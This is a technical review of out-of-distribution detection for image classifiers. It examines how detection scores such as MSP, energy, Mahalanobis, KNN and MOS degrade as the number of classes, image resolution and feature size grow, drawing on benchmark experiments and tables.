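# Why out-of-distribution detection degrades as input and output dimensionality grow

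## What out-of-distribution detection is and which dimensions can grow

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike any in a machine learning model's training data. A model with an OOD detector processes familiar inputs, called in-distribution (ID), as usual, and passes the others to a person or falls back on a safe default. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture rather than label it as the most similar dish. The paper dates the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017.

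Researchers developed most of the early out-of-distribution detectors for images on small pictures in ten or a hundred classes. The same detectors make far more mistakes on large photographs in a thousand classes. A large photograph has more pixels, the network that processes it usually computes longer internal vectors, and the classifier has more classes to choose from. Any of these three differences might cause the extra mistakes.

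### A truck among plants and sea animals

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, imagine showing a picture of a truck to a classifier for 200 kinds of plant and 200 kinds of marine animal. The classifier has no category for trucks and cannot reject the picture, because its last step, the softmax, converts one raw number per class into 400 probabilities that add up to one. Some plant or marine animal will always get the highest probability, and that probability may well be high. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, it gave the top digit an average probability of 91%.

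A detector supplies the missing refusal. It computes a single number for the image $x$, the score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \gamma, \qquad \text{reject } x \text{ as OOD if } S(x) < \gamma.$$

A higher score means an image is more in-distribution (ID). Practitioners usually set the threshold $\gamma$ so that 95% of ID images pass. Choosing $\gamma$ this way requires only ID images, which is useful because nobody can list in advance everything a camera might capture. However, the detector then rejects 5% of ordinary plant and fish images.

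An input can differ from the training data in two ways. A new class, such as the truck, is a semantic shift. A known class with a changed appearance, such as a blurred or sketched fish, is a covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats both as OOD, but most benchmarks count only new classes. *COOkeD* (2025) follows this convention, on the grounds that a classifier ought to cope with the blurred fish. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none.

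### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The body of an image classifier turns an image into a list of $m$ numbers, the feature vector $z$. The final layer computes a weighted sum of those features for each of the $C$ classes, which gives the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. The softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Three common out-of-distribution scores are computed from the logits alone.

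The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

They did not think this probability was a good measure of confidence, as the noise experiment shows. But they pointed out that it tends to be lower for unknown images than for correctly classified ones, and a detector only needs that ordering.

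Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, skip the conversion to probabilities and take the largest logit, a score known as MaxLogit:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_c f_c(x).$$

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, pools all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}.$$

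(Strictly this is the negative of the energy. Energy in their sense is low for familiar inputs, so the sign has to flip for higher to mean more in-distribution.)

The three are close relatives. Taking the logarithm of the MSP formula gives

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x),$$

so MSP depends only on the gaps between logits. Add 5 to every logit and MSP stays where it was, while MaxLogit and the energy score both rise by 5. If familiar images tend to produce larger logits across the board, MSP throws that information away. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on photographs of objects. One of its own test images had an MSP of 1.0 and a picture of a house number had 0.99, yet the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. They chose the pair to make the point, so it says little about how often the difference matters.

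### Scores from the features or from the image itself

The final layer discards part of what the network has computed. With 512 features and ten classes, the logits can respond to at most ten independent directions of the feature vector. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot because every score built from the logits misses an unknown image that happens to produce confident logits. Other scores therefore use the features directly.

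Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how training features spread around their class averages. The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance to the nearest average, in units of that spread:

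$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

A deviation counts for more in directions where the training features vary less. Squared distance and plain distance give the same ranking. The formula suits features that form one bell-shaped cloud per class, all with the same shape. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by showing that such clouds lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. This shows that the assumption is compatible with a softmax classifier, but not that it is true. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) ran a statistical test on real features, and the classes failed it.

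Sun and colleagues drop the assumption. They rescale every feature vector to length one, measure the distance from the new image to each training image, and keep the $k$-th smallest:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} - z_{(k)} \right\rVert,$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the rescaled feature vector of the $k$-th nearest training image. The rescaling turns out to be essential. Familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than unknown ones, so the raw distances between two familiar images can be large, the opposite of what the method needs.

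Feature scores also have a weakness. The network learned its features to tell plants from fish, and that training did not require it to preserve what distinguishes a truck from a whale. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more generally that logit scores measure whether a prediction is unconfident and feature scores measure whether the features are atypical. Neither measures whether the image came from the training distribution, so the detector can make some errors that no choice of threshold can remove.

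A density-based score seems to answer that objection directly because it needs neither the classifier nor its labels. A generative model learns to estimate how probable an image's pixel values are, and the score is the logarithm of that estimate, $S_{\text{density}}(x) = \log p_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace the proposal to a 1994 paper by Bishop, but they also found that such models can rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones.

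### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers summarise how well a score separates known from unknown images. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. An FPR95 of 17% means the detector accepts about 170 of every 1,000 OOD images, while at 77% it accepts about 770 and offers little protection.

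FPR95 and AUROC can disagree. Sun and colleagues tested the energy and Mahalanobis scores on the same ten-class network. Both scores had an average FPR95 of 38%, but the AUROC was 93% for energy and 86.5% for Mahalanobis. Neither measure accounts for how rare unknown images are. If 100 images in a stream of 100,000 are unknown, a detector with an FPR95 of 17% catches 83 of them but also refuses about 5,000 ordinary images.

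Papers define FPR95 differently, so values from different tables may not be comparable. The definition above, which *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) also uses, treats ID images as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

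### The datasets, and what makes an unknown image near or far

Experiments in this field take one dataset as the known world and draw the unknown images from others. These supply the known classes:

- **CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:** colour photographs of objects at 32×32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes, with 50,000 training images each.
- **ImageNet-1K:** about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them animals and household objects.
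- **ImageNet-200:** a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.
- **MNIST and FashionMNIST:** 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits and of clothing, ten classes each.

The following mostly serve as unknowns, and CIFAR and MNIST often do so too:

- **SVHN:** photographs of house numbers.
- **Tiny ImageNet:** reduced images from 200 ImageNet classes.
- **Textures:** 5,640 images of surface patterns.
- **SUN, Places365 and LSUN:** indoor and outdoor scenes.
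- **iNaturalist:** plants and animals, from which Huang and Li took 10,000 images of 110 plant classes absent from ImageNet-1K.
- **Species:** a collection of some 700,000 images of living things.
- **OpenImage-O:** a varied selection from the Open Images collection.
- **SSB-hard:** 49,000 images in 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection behind ImageNet-1K.
- **NINCO:** 5,879 images that its makers picked by hand.

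Some unknown images are harder to detect than others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, a shared benchmark, call an unknown dataset near-OOD if it has new classes in much the same visual style, and far-OOD if the style obviously changes too. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. Researchers still use this distinction, for instance Genç et al. (2026) in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. According to *Don't Replace, Complement* (November 2026), detectors that work on an already trained classifier are highly effective on far-OOD images but still noticeably weaker on near-OOD ones.

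Near-OOD and far-OOD mean something slightly different for ImageNet-1K. Its thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues saw no clean way to decide by content which test sets are near, so they sorted them by how badly existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder than far-OOD on ImageNet-1K partly by construction, and near-OOD results there are not directly comparable with those on CIFAR-10. The first version of OpenOOD listed only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD for ImageNet-1K, and version 1.5 moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O into the far group.

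### Pixels, features and classes

"Dimensionality" can refer to any of three quantities here.

The input dimension is the number of values in the image, which is height times width times three for the colour channels. A 32×32 image has 3,072 values and a 224×224 image has 150,528, which is 49 times as many. The larger image does not necessarily contain more information, because enlarging a small image to 224×224 adds values without adding detail.

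The feature dimension is the length $m$ of the vector $z$. The network's design fixes this length, which is often between 512 and 2,048. Networks in the widely used ResNet family average over all positions in the image just before the final layer, so a given network produces a vector of the same length whatever the image size.

The output dimension is the number of classes $C$: 10 for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for ImageNet-1K, and roughly 21,000 for ImageNet-21K.

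The scores depend on different dimensions, so there is no reason to expect one kind of growth to hurt all of them equally. MSP, MaxLogit and energy are functions of $C$ logits, and pixels or features can affect them only through those logits. KNN uses distances in the $m$-dimensional feature space. The Mahalanobis score depends on both $m$ and $C$, because it works in the same feature space but takes a minimum over $C$ class averages. A density-based score must account for every pixel value and may not involve classes.

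In principle an experimenter can change each dimension separately. Huang and Li, for example, used ImageNet-1K at 480×480 pixels, which is 691,200 values per image, with the same thousand classes that others classify at 224×224. In practice most comparisons of small and large settings move from CIFAR to ImageNet, and then everything moves at once. The experiments of Sun and colleagues, who ran the same scores in both settings, show how much:

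| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Feature dimension | 512 | 2,048 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | about 1,200 |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Accuracy on known classes | 94% | 75% |
| Unknown images | SVHN, LSUN, iSUN (part of SUN), Textures, Places365 | iNaturalist, SUN, Places365, Textures |

Several of these rows have nothing to do with dimension. The classifier in the right-hand column is much less accurate, has fewer examples of each class, and is tested on different unknowns. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that the classes in CIFAR-10 are fairly distinct, whereas many in ImageNet-1K look alike. If a detector does worse in the right-hand column, we can't tell from this comparison whether pixels, features, classes or something else is responsible. Finding the cause requires experiments that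 change one row and hold most of the others fixed. Researchers have run such experiments far more often for the number of classes than for image size.

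## Experiments that vary the number of classes

Huang and Li ran the most direct test of class count. They built classifiers for random subsets of ImageNet-1K with 50, 200, 300 and so on up to the full 1,000 classes. They tested every classifier on the same four collections of out-of-distribution images (iNaturalist, SUN, Places365 and Textures) and kept the image size and network the same. The average FPR95 of the MSP score rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

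### Separating class count from the amount of training data

Adding classes usually means adding training images too, so Huang and Li ran the experiment in two ways. In the first, they used 700 training images per class, so the total grew from 35,000 images with 50 classes to 700,000 with 1,000. In the second, they held the total at 35,000, which matches the first design at 50 classes but leaves only 35 images per class at 1,000 classes.

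On iNaturalist, the FPR95 of MSP rose by 42.34 points in the first design, from 21.02% to 63.36%. A shortage of data can't explain that rise, because the classifiers with more classes had as many examples per class and far more in total. In the second design, FPR95 rose by 56.74 points. The difference, about 14 points, is roughly the effect of having 35 examples per class instead of 700. On these images, multiplying the number of classes by twenty therefore raised FPR95 about three times as much as dividing the examples per class by twenty.

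The largest rise in FPR95 the paper quotes is on Places365 in the second design, from 14.45% to 88.02%. Most of this increase also seems to come from the larger number of classes. When Huang and Li trained on all of ImageNet-1K, with no shortage of examples, MSP still had an FPR95 of 81.44% on Places365.

Comparing the two designs also helps address the concern that the larger classifiers were undertrained. The paper gives a schedule of 20,000 training steps with 512 images each. If the class-count experiments followed it, classifiers in the first design would have trained on each image about 290 times with 50 classes but only about 15 times with 1,000. In the second design, every classifier would have trained on each image about 290 times, yet MSP deteriorated even more than in the first.

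### A network that had already seen all 1,000 classes

For each subset, Huang and Li started from the same network, a 101-layer ResNet from the BiT-S family that Google had already trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. They report that in the main experiments they froze this network and trained only a new final layer. The "50-class classifier" is therefore a 50-class final layer on top of features learned from 1,000 classes.

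This helps identify which dimension causes the degradation, because a given unknown image has the same pixels and the same feature vector whether the classifier has 50 classes or 1,000. Only the final layer and the known images that set the threshold change, so neither input dimension nor feature dimension can have caused the rise.

Freezing the network makes it harder to predict how a real 50-class classifier would behave. A network trained from scratch on 50 classes would only have to learn features that separate those 50, which might carry much less information about unfamiliar objects. Its FPR95 could well start above 17%, which would make the rise from 50 to 1,000 classes smaller. When Huang and Li unfroze more of the network in a separate experiment with the full ImageNet-1K, classification accuracy improved but OOD detection got worse in some cases, so results from a frozen network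 do not necessarily carry over to one that has been trained throughout.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of having more classes from the effect of the classifier confusing them more often. The paper reports accuracy only for 1,000 classes, where the ordinary classifier was right 75.20% of the time. Choosing among 50 random classes is much easier, so accuracy almost certainly fell as classes were added. A classifier that often confuses its own classes gives many familiar images a low MSP. The threshold must then be lowered to keep accepting 95% of them, so more unknown images are accepted too.

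As the number of known classes grows, a given unknown image is more likely to resemble one of them, even though the set of unknown images stays fixed. For example, the unknown scenes from SUN include oceans and snowfields, which can look like ImageNet-1K's seashore and alp classes. A random subset of 50 ImageNet-1K classes has only a one-in-twenty chance of containing the seashore class. Adding varied classes to a classifier in practice would make detection harder in the same way, but this is a separate cause from the larger number of logits.

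Huang and Li varied the number of classes only for MSP and their own method. They tested the energy and Mahalanobis scores only with 1,000 classes, so the experiment does not show how quickly those scores deteriorate as the number of classes grows. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) derives a decline for an energy-type score, but in an idealised Gaussian model.

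### Grouping the classes

Huang and Li suggest that a detector for 1,000 classes has too many fine decisions to make. It is easier to tell whether an image shows any animal at all than whether it shows one of several hundred particular animals. Their method, the Minimum Others Score (MOS), builds on this idea:

1. Divide the $C$ classes into $K$ groups. The standard version uses ImageNet's eight broad categories: animal, artifact, geological formation, fungus, natural object, person, plant and miscellaneous.
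2. Add one extra class, "others", to each group. The final layer now has $C+K$ outputs.
3. Apply a separate softmax within each group $\mathcal{G}_k$, so that the probabilities in each group, including "others", add up to one:

$$p_c^k(x) = \frac{e^{f_c^k(x)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{G}_k} e^{f_{c'}^k(x)}}.$$

4. Train the final layer on all groups at once. A photograph of a goldfish has the label "goldfish" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven. The training loss is the sum of the usual classification losses over the groups.
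5. For a new image, find the lowest "others" probability in any group and put a minus sign in front of it:

$$S_{\text{MOS}}(x) = -\min_{1 \le k \le K} p_{\text{others}}^k(x).$$

The earlier classifier for plants and marine animals could have one group for each. A truck might get an "others" probability of 0.97 in the plant group and 0.94 in the animal group. Its score is −0.94, which is low, so the detector rejects it. A fish might get 0.99 in the plant group and 0.03 in the animal group. Its score is −0.03, and the detector accepts it because an input needs a low "others" probability in only one group.

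The method needs no OOD images for training, because images from other groups, such as fish, serve as examples of "others" for the plant group. Huang and Li assign an accepted image to the most probable class in any group, excluding "others". Accuracy on ImageNet-1K was 75.16%, practically unchanged. Scoring 60,000 images took 3.2 minutes, compared with 3.1 for MSP and 145.4 for the Mahalanobis score.

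Grouping the classes made detection much less sensitive to their number. In the first design, the FPR95 of MOS on iNaturalist rose by 4.76 points between 50 and 1,000 classes, compared with 42.34 points for MSP. Grouping gave less protection when examples were scarce. In the second design, MOS worsened by 38.73 points on Places365, roughly half as much as MSP.

Huang and Li compared MOS with five earlier scores, using all 1,000 classes and the full training set. One of these, Liang and colleagues' ODIN, is a version of MSP that divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters the image before scoring it. Another, Hendrycks and colleagues' KL matching, compares an image's full list of class probabilities with a typical list for each class. All columns except the last give FPR95.

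| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places365 | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 63.69% | 79.98% | 81.44% | 82.73% | 76.96% | 79.29% |
| ODIN | 62.69% | 71.67% | 76.27% | 81.31% | 72.99% | 82.56% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34% | 88.43% | 89.75% | 52.23% | 81.69% | 62.02% |
| Energy | 64.91% | 65.33% | 73.02% | 80.87% | 71.03% | 82.74% |
| KL matching | 27.36% | 67.52% | 72.61% | 49.70% | 54.30% | 83.82% |
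| MOS | 9.28% | 40.63% | 49.54% | 60.43% | 39.97% | 90.11% |

In 2021, replacing MSP with energy, which is computed from the same logits, gained only six points on average. MOS did best overall, mostly because of its results on iNaturalist and the two scene datasets, but it still accepted about half of the unknown scenes from Places365. KL matching and the Mahalanobis score both beat MOS on Textures. However, the Mahalanobis score was the worst of the six on iNaturalist, where its AUROC of 46.33% means that unknown plants tended to score slightly higher than known images.

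### Grouping by meaning and grouping at random

MOS simultaneously groups related classes, shortens each softmax, and adds the "others" class. Huang and Li also formed groups without using the ImageNet categories, either by clustering classes by their average feature vectors or by assigning them at random. They tried ten different numbers of groups, five of which are shown here with the average FPR95. For comparison, MSP without groups had an average FPR95 of 76.96%.

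| Number of groups | ImageNet categories | Clustering | Random |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 52.81% | 53.11% | 66.40% |
| 8 | 39.97% | 58.81% | 68.27% |
| 36 | 42.33% | 66.98% | 66.96% |
| 225 | 67.84% | 71.53% | 75.90% |
| 789 | 81.42% | 78.48% | 80.94% |

Eight random groups improved on MSP by about 9 points, and the eight ImageNet categories by 37, so roughly a quarter of the gain does not depend on the groups being meaningful.

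Shorter softmaxes don't explain even that quarter well, because two random groups of about 500 classes each did slightly better than eight random groups of 125. The "others" class is a more likely explanation, since it trains the final layer to reject images as well as classify them. Grouping by ImageNet category also works far better than random grouping, even though nearly 400 of the 1,000 classes are animals, which makes the animal softmax about three times as long as one for a random group of 125.

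Grouping classes by meaning probably matters because some classes are similar. ImageNet-1K, for example, has separate classes for the Siberian husky and the malamute, which look much alike. If a husky's probability is split between them, its MSP is low. When MOS uses the ImageNet categories, both breeds are in the animal group, so the split leaves that group's "others" probability low and the detector accepts the dog. Random grouping will usually put the breeds in different groups, where the correct answer for each breed in the other's group is "others". Uncertainty about the breed then becomes uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the group at all.

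This would also explain the bottom row of the table, where all three versions do worse than plain MSP. With 789 groups, most groups contain a single real class, and nearly every pair of similar classes is split up. Random groups do as badly as the ImageNet categories, even though their sizes can be almost equal. This counts against Huang and Li's suspicion that uneven group sizes hurt the ImageNet categories when they are divided this finely.

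Random groups lower classification accuracy by about one percentage point relative to the ImageNet categories, while clustering lowers it by only 0.16 points. Clustering is therefore a reasonable substitute when classes have no ready-made taxonomy, though it loses about half of the improvement at eight groups. How much meaningful groups help also depends on the unknown images. Moving from eight random groups to the eight ImageNet categories cut the FPR95 on iNaturalist from 47.47% to 9.28%, but on Textures only from 65.25% to 60.43%.

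### More labels for the same images

In the experiments on ImageNet subsets, each additional class also added new kinds of pictures. Labelling the same pictures more finely, for example by replacing "dog" with the names of breeds, also increases the number of classes. If having more classes were harmful in itself, finer labels should make detection worse.

*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) found the opposite. Models trained with fine labels were consistently better at OOD detection than models trained with coarse ones. Coarse labels lowered the best result across methods in each setting. The loss varied between methods and was especially large for one called Relation.

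The two results are compatible. Fine labels can force a network to learn features that separate breeds, and those features may also help to separate a known animal from an unknown one. Huang and Li's frozen features could not improve in this way because they were the same for every class count. Finer labels also don't broaden the range of training images, whereas adding a random ImageNet class usually does. MOS keeps all the fine labels and only adds a few coarse decisions, so its success is not a reason to train on eight broad classes and discard the fine labels.

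Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, included a similar pair of datasets, CIFAR-100 with its usual 100 classes and SuperCIFAR-100 with the same photographs under 20 broader labels. The unknown images are the same for both. The comparison also removes part of the accuracy problem, because it compares unknown images only with known images that the classifier labeled correctly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that earlier benchmarks, including both versions of OpenOOD, used datasets with different numbers of classes without examining the effect of that number.

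The paper's main finding about class count is that Monte Carlo dropout involves a trade-off that depends on the number of classes. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the same image through the network many times and combines the predictions.

Their choices of training settings point to a similar dependence for ordinary dropout. They trained a small convolutional network, VGG-13, under three training schemes and used validation images to decide whether to include dropout. For the energy score, they chose dropout under all three schemes on CIFAR-10 and SuperCIFAR-100, under one on CIFAR-100, and under none on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The comparison between SuperCIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100 is the most informative because only the labels differ. However, the validation images were all in-distribution,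 and the measure used to choose the settings counts ordinary classification mistakes. The pattern is evidence that the best settings change with the number of classes, but it does not establish that unknown images become harder to detect.

### Changing a list of class names

Researchers can also vary the number of classes with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a list of class names, so they can add classes by adding names to the list. The image features stay fixed, as in Huang and Li's experiments, and there is no final layer to retrain.

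*COOkeD* compared several OOD detectors built on CLIP, using first ImageNet-200 and then ImageNet-1K as the known classes, with the same unknown images for both. Near-OOD detection was more than ten points worse with 1,000 classes, which the paper attributes to the larger set of labels. This extends the 2021 result to newer models and other scores. It has the same weakness as that result, though, because the 800 additional classes also add new kinds of object that may resemble the unknown images.

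Results with fewer classes suggest that the variety of the classes matters more than their number. *CLIPScope* (2024), another detector based on CLIP, used sets of 10, 20 and 100 ImageNet classes and drew its unknown images from the same four sources as Huang and Li. The average FPR95 was between 5% and 9% for all three sets. The ten-class set had the highest, 8.97%, so performance did not steadily worsen as the number of classes rose from 10 to 100.

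The same detector had an even lower FPR95 on CUB-200, which has 200 bird species, and on datasets of pet breeds and 101 kinds of food. *CLIPScope* attributes this to their narrow subject matter. CUB-200 has twenty times as many classes as a set of ten assorted objects, but its images vary much less, and a landscape or a patch of fabric looks like none of them. The datasets also differ in many other ways, and unknown bird species would surely have been a harder test for the bird classifier.

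### Two, three or a handful of classes

Some detectors do worse when there are very few classes. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes a detector that compresses a network's features into as many numbers as there are classes and then tries to reconstruct them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is out of distribution. The method performed well with random selections of eight, six and four CIFAR-10 classes, but not with two. The weakness is specific to this design, in which removing classes also shrinks the compressed description, and two numbers can hold little information about an image.

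Outside image recognition, *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained on two classes with networks trained on three. The networks classify imagined or actual movements from electrical signals on the scalp, as a brain-computer interface does. Each of the three datasets has four classes, such as left hand, right hand, feet and tongue. The researchers tested whether a network could recognise a class left out of its training as unknown.

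Seven detection methods on three datasets gave 21 comparisons between two and three known classes, and 17 showed no statistically significant difference. The other four came from two of the datasets. On one, the energy score did better with two classes. On the other, the energy score, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of separately trained networks all did better with three.

Detection performance had little room to fall, because with three known classes the softmax score had a median AUROC of about 55% on two of the datasets and 67% on the third, where 50% is chance. Adding a third class also increased the training data by half, which could hide a small drop in detection performance caused by the extra class. Classification performance predicted detection performance better than the number of classes did. For the softmax score, networks that classified the known movements well also tended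 to detect the unknown one, with rank correlations from 0.37 to 0.77 across the datasets.

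## Experiments that vary image size

Huang and Li changed the number of classes and kept the images at one size. The matching experiment for image size would keep the classes, train a classifier at several resolutions, and test the same detectors on the same unknown images each time. Hardly anyone seems to have published this experiment for detectors built on classifiers, although suitable training images exist. *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (2017) supplied all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K at 16×16, 32×32 and 64×64 pixels. Training a classifier on all 1,000 classes at 32×32, the size of CIFAR images, would show directly how much of the difficulty of detection on ImageNet-1K remains when the images are smaller.

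The available evidence is less direct, but most of it suggests that larger images make detection slightly easier when the classes stay the same.

### The same classes in larger images

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, comes in versions for different image sizes. Peng, Lu and colleagues (*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, 2026) tested two detectors on one CLIP design, ViT-L/14, at its default size of 224×224 pixels and at 336×336, which has 2.25 times as many pixels. The known classes were those of ImageNet-1K at both sizes. The detectors were their own and an earlier one, NegLabel. Both compare an image with the names of the known classes and with words unrelated to them. The table gives FPR95.

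| Unknown images | NegLabel, 224 | NegLabel, 336 | Peng and colleagues, 224 | Peng and colleagues, 336 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| iNaturalist | 1.77% | 1.12% | 1.64% | 1.05% |
| SUN | 22.33% | 21.84% | 19.25% | 17.04% |
| Places365 | 32.22% | 31.79% | 31.04% | 30.06% |
| Textures | 42.92% | 40.46% | 40.67% | 38.21% |
| Average | 24.81% | 23.80% | 23.15% | 21.59% |

FPR95 fell in all eight comparisons, by at most 2.5 points, and average AUROC rose by about 0.3 points for both detectors. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) also found better detection at 336×336 on ImageNet-1K.

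The extra pixels may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI made its 336-pixel CLIP by training the 224-pixel version further on larger images, so the two models differ in training as well as input size. The larger input also gets more processing, because ViT-L/14 cuts an image into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 256 patches at 224 pixels and 576 at 336.

Results for two smaller CLIP models suggest that the number of patches matters. Both take 224×224 images, but one cuts them into 49 patches and the other into 196. The detector of Peng and colleagues had an average FPR95 of 24.92% with the coarse patches and 22.37% with the fine ones. That is a bigger gain than the larger images brought, with no additional pixels at all. (These two models also had separate training runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

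Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, compared 525 classifiers, all with the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K. For each classifier, they sorted the unknown classes of ImageNet-21K by the classifier's average confidence on them and built eleven tests, from easy to nearly impossible. With MSP as the score, classification accuracy predicted detection best, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Detection correlated moderately with image size and weakly with feature dimension. The best classifier at every level of difficulty was a vision transformer with 384×384 inputs.

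The correlation makes a strong harmful effect of image size less plausible, but it doesn't show that larger images helped, because classifiers with large inputs also tend to be large and accurate.

### More pixels without more detail

Enlarging small photographs comes close to testing input dimension by itself. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) enlarged the 32×32 images of CIFAR-100 (known) and CIFAR-10 (unknown) to fit a large vision transformer. With the Mahalanobis score, AUROC was 97.72% for a version of the network with 224×224 inputs and 97.98% for one with 384×384 inputs.

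The 384-pixel version receives 442,368 values per image, 144 times as many as the original photograph contains, and still separates two very similar datasets almost perfectly. This suggests that high input dimension alone need not make detection fail. However, the network was pretrained on a far larger image collection before it was trained on CIFAR-100, and a network without that pretraining might perform less well.

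### Why real detail can help

*RADIOlogy* (2026) describes a detector for defective factory products and gives its average AUROC on seven industrial datasets at five image sizes: 89.6% at 224×224 pixels, 92.1% at 384, 92.6% at 448, 93.0% at 512 and 92.7% at 672. The paper attributes the improvement to defects covering more pixels in larger images, which gives them more influence on the summary the network computes. For example, a scratch two pixels wide at 224 is six pixels wide at 672.

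Higher resolution helps only up to a point. The same detector located defects most accurately at 448 pixels, and at higher resolutions it did considerably worse on datasets of surface textures. The paper suggests that each patch then covers too little of the surface to be informative. In a similar sweep with a fixed network, *ReFP-AD* (2026) reports an AUROC of 98.2% at 224 pixels, 98.3% at 336 and 98.6% at 448, though scores this high leave little room for improvement.

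Higher resolution probably helps defect inspection more than it helps the usual OOD task, because a defect is a small flaw on a familiar object, while telling a truck from a fish takes no fine detail. But near-OOD images can also differ from a known class only in a small detail. Galil and colleagues give the example of the viceroy, a butterfly that is absent from ImageNet-1K but looks almost exactly like the monarch, a known class. The viceroy has a thin black line across its hindwing that the monarch lacks, and at 32×32 pixels that line could easily vanish. But every classifier in their study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs, so a network may not use a detail even when it is visible.

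### Training on larger images

All these comparisons either test an already trained detector on different images or compare models that were trained differently. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models at different image resolutions. They used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet-1K, at 32×32, 64×64, 128×128 and 224×224 pixels, and kept the number of weights in each architecture the same across resolutions.

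"Out-of-distribution generalization" in their title refers to how useful a network's features are for new datasets, and they did not test any OOD detector. They froze each trained network, fitted a linear classifier to its features for each of eight other datasets (birds, aircraft, flowers and so on), and measured the classifier's accuracy. The table gives the average over the eight datasets. "Augmented" means training included random crops and flips.

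| Network | 32×32 | 224×224 | 32×32, augmented | 224×224, augmented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGGm-11 | 36.7% | 42.0% | 44.1% | 53.9% |
| VGGm-17 | 22.4% | 34.9% | 36.0% | 51.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 16.9% | 40.3% | 34.9% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 15.7% | 35.9% | 33.6% | 51.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | 32.3% | 32.0% | 32.6% | 45.8% |
| ViT-Tiny+ | 30.7% | 28.0% | 35.6% | 50.0% |

With augmentation, all six networks gained 10 to 19 points from the larger images. Without it, the two vision transformers did slightly worse at 224 pixels, so larger images don't always help, even for transfer.

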